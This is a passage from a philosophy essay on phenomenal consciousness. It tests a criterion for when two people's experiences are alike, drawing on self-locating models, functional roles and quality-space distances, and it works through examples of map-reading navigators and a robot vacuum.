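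In *Being No One* (2003), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that the brain contains a model of the whole organism. People don't recognise it as a model, so they seem to themselves to be selves looking out at a world. But Metzinger doesn't use this self-model to explain the difference between shades. People can tell apart two shades of green side by side that they can't recognise again separately, so they often can't tell by introspection whether the same shade has returned. Metzinger looks to the brain for criteria of sameness between the simplest sensory qualities.

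The simplified model of attention in Graziano's attention schema theory can describe attention to a tomato and attention to a lettuce in the same way. The two experiences differ because the visual system represents the colours differently, and Graziano doesn't think there is a further inner quality to explain. If two people's brains represented a tomato and their attention to it in the same way, their experiences would therefore match in every respect the theory recognises.

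In "Consciousness as Recursive, Spatiotemporal Self-Location" (2010), Frederic Peters argues that a moving animal constantly needs a frame of reference centred on "I, here, now". He claims that when the brain feeds this frame back into its own processing, it produces a feeling of being oneself at a place and time. That might explain what all of Dora's experiences have in common, but it can't by itself explain how her experience of red differs from her experience of green, since she is equally herself, here and now, in both.

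Thomas W. Clark comes closest to the proposed criterion. In "Killing the Observer" (2005), he describes consciousness as content that controls behaviour and forms an integrated representation of the organism in its world. He thinks sensory qualities seem private and unrelated to any function because people use them to represent things but don't directly represent the qualities themselves. If so, the apparent difference between a quality and its function results from a limit on what people can represent, and two people whose contents have the same function have the same qualities. This limit explains why inverted colours seem possible, whether or not they are. To rule them out, Clark must also claim that content is all there is to phenomenal character.

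### Whose experience it is and what it is like

Self-location may explain why an experience belongs to someone without explaining what the experience is like. In *Phenomenally Mine*, Howell and Thompson (2016) discuss the claim that eating chocolate involves both a chocolatey taste and a feeling that the taste is "for me", but they find it hard to see what this feeling is supposed to be. If the feeling exists, the dot on a self-locating map is a good candidate to explain it, since a map without a dot isn't centred on anyone. But moving the dot doesn't change the ink the map is drawn in, so the dot may leave the taste itself unexplained. Ismael similarly says, in a note to her 1999 article, that knowing which body is yours doesn't determine what its states are like.

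A defender of the criterion can answer that it applies to the whole model, including the marks for lakes and tomatoes as well as the dot, and that the role of those marks settles the quality. But the dot distinguished this proposal from other functional accounts. If the other marks settle the quality, the proposal has no obvious advantage over ordinary functionalism as an account of how red looks.

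The criterion would also be far too broad as a claim about when experience exists. Some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of a flat, mark their own position on it and plan a route around the furniture, but few people think these robots experience the furniture.

The criterion of sameness applies only where there are two experiences to compare, so the robot is not a direct counterexample. A guitar string's length and tension determine its pitch, but the string makes no sound until someone plucks it. Similarly, a content's role might determine what an experience is like without being enough to produce one. The robot's model is also very limited. Its mark for a chair affects its route, whereas your experience of a chair also affects what you remember, expect and want. Still, the case removes one reason to accept the criterion. If a self-locating model can exist without experience, matching models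 don't explain why two people's experiences should match.

Contents with the same role can also differ in character within one person, and we don't have to imagine inverted colours to find an example. You might step round a table because you see its edge in daylight or because you touch it in the dark. Both experiences put the edge at the same place on your inner map and lead to the same step, but seeing the edge is very different from feeling it.

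The usual answer is to include more of a content's role in the criterion. Sight gives you the colour of the table and works from across the room, while touch gives you its temperature and stops when you lift your hand. Most of these differences have little to do with finding your way, so the more of them the criterion includes, the more it becomes a claim about functional role in general.

A criterion based on a content's role has to compare what the content contributes across many situations. Seeing red, for example, helps you to pick out, remember and classify objects. If the role were the action that the content leads to, seeing a red traffic light, which makes you stop, and seeing a red tomato, which may make you reach out, could not be alike in colour.

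### Adding similarity to role

The best way to improve the criterion is probably to require that experiences match in their similarities to other experiences as well as in their roles. Crimson and vermilion might play the same role in someone's life, because she treats things of either colour as red and never needs to choose between them, but still look different to her. A quality space represents that difference as a distance between the two colours.

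Roles also help where similarities alone don't settle how to match hues, because roles include Van Gulick's relations to things outside the space of colours. An evenly spaced circle of four hues can be matched with itself in eight ways that preserve the similarities. Only two of these match the hue associated with ripe fruit to itself, and only one of those two also matches the hue associated with lemons to itself.

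In symbols, let m pair each of one person's experiences with one of another's. Let d₁ and d₂ be the distances within each person's quality space, and let r₁ and r₂ give the part that each experience plays. The combined criterion requires

d₂(m(p), m(q)) = d₁(p, q) and r₂(m(p)) = r₁(p)

for all experiences p and q. Two experiences are alike if such an m pairs them.

We can test this on the navigators. Suppose that blue and green inks are 2 units apart and that red is 6 units from each. The smaller the distance between two inks, the more easily a navigator confuses them in poor light. Fay's map uses green for the lake, blue for the forest and red for the road.

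| Pair of features | Dora | Emil | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and forest | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Forest and road | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Lake and road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In good light, all three navigators reach the lake equally well. At dusk, Dora and Fay sometimes walk into the forest when they want water, while Emil sometimes does so when he wants the road. The combined criterion therefore separates Emil from Dora, although the simpler version counted them as alike in good light. Adding similarity also makes the criterion easier to test, because it then predicts which mistakes people will make.

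Fay and Dora match in every role and distance, but the ink that stands for the lake on Fay's map stands for the forest on Dora's. Someone who thinks phenomenal character depends on the ink will say that the lake still looks different to Fay than it does to Dora. A functionalist will answer that the ink is only what the map is made of, and that nothing in Fay's or Dora's experience corresponds to it apart from the distances and the roles.
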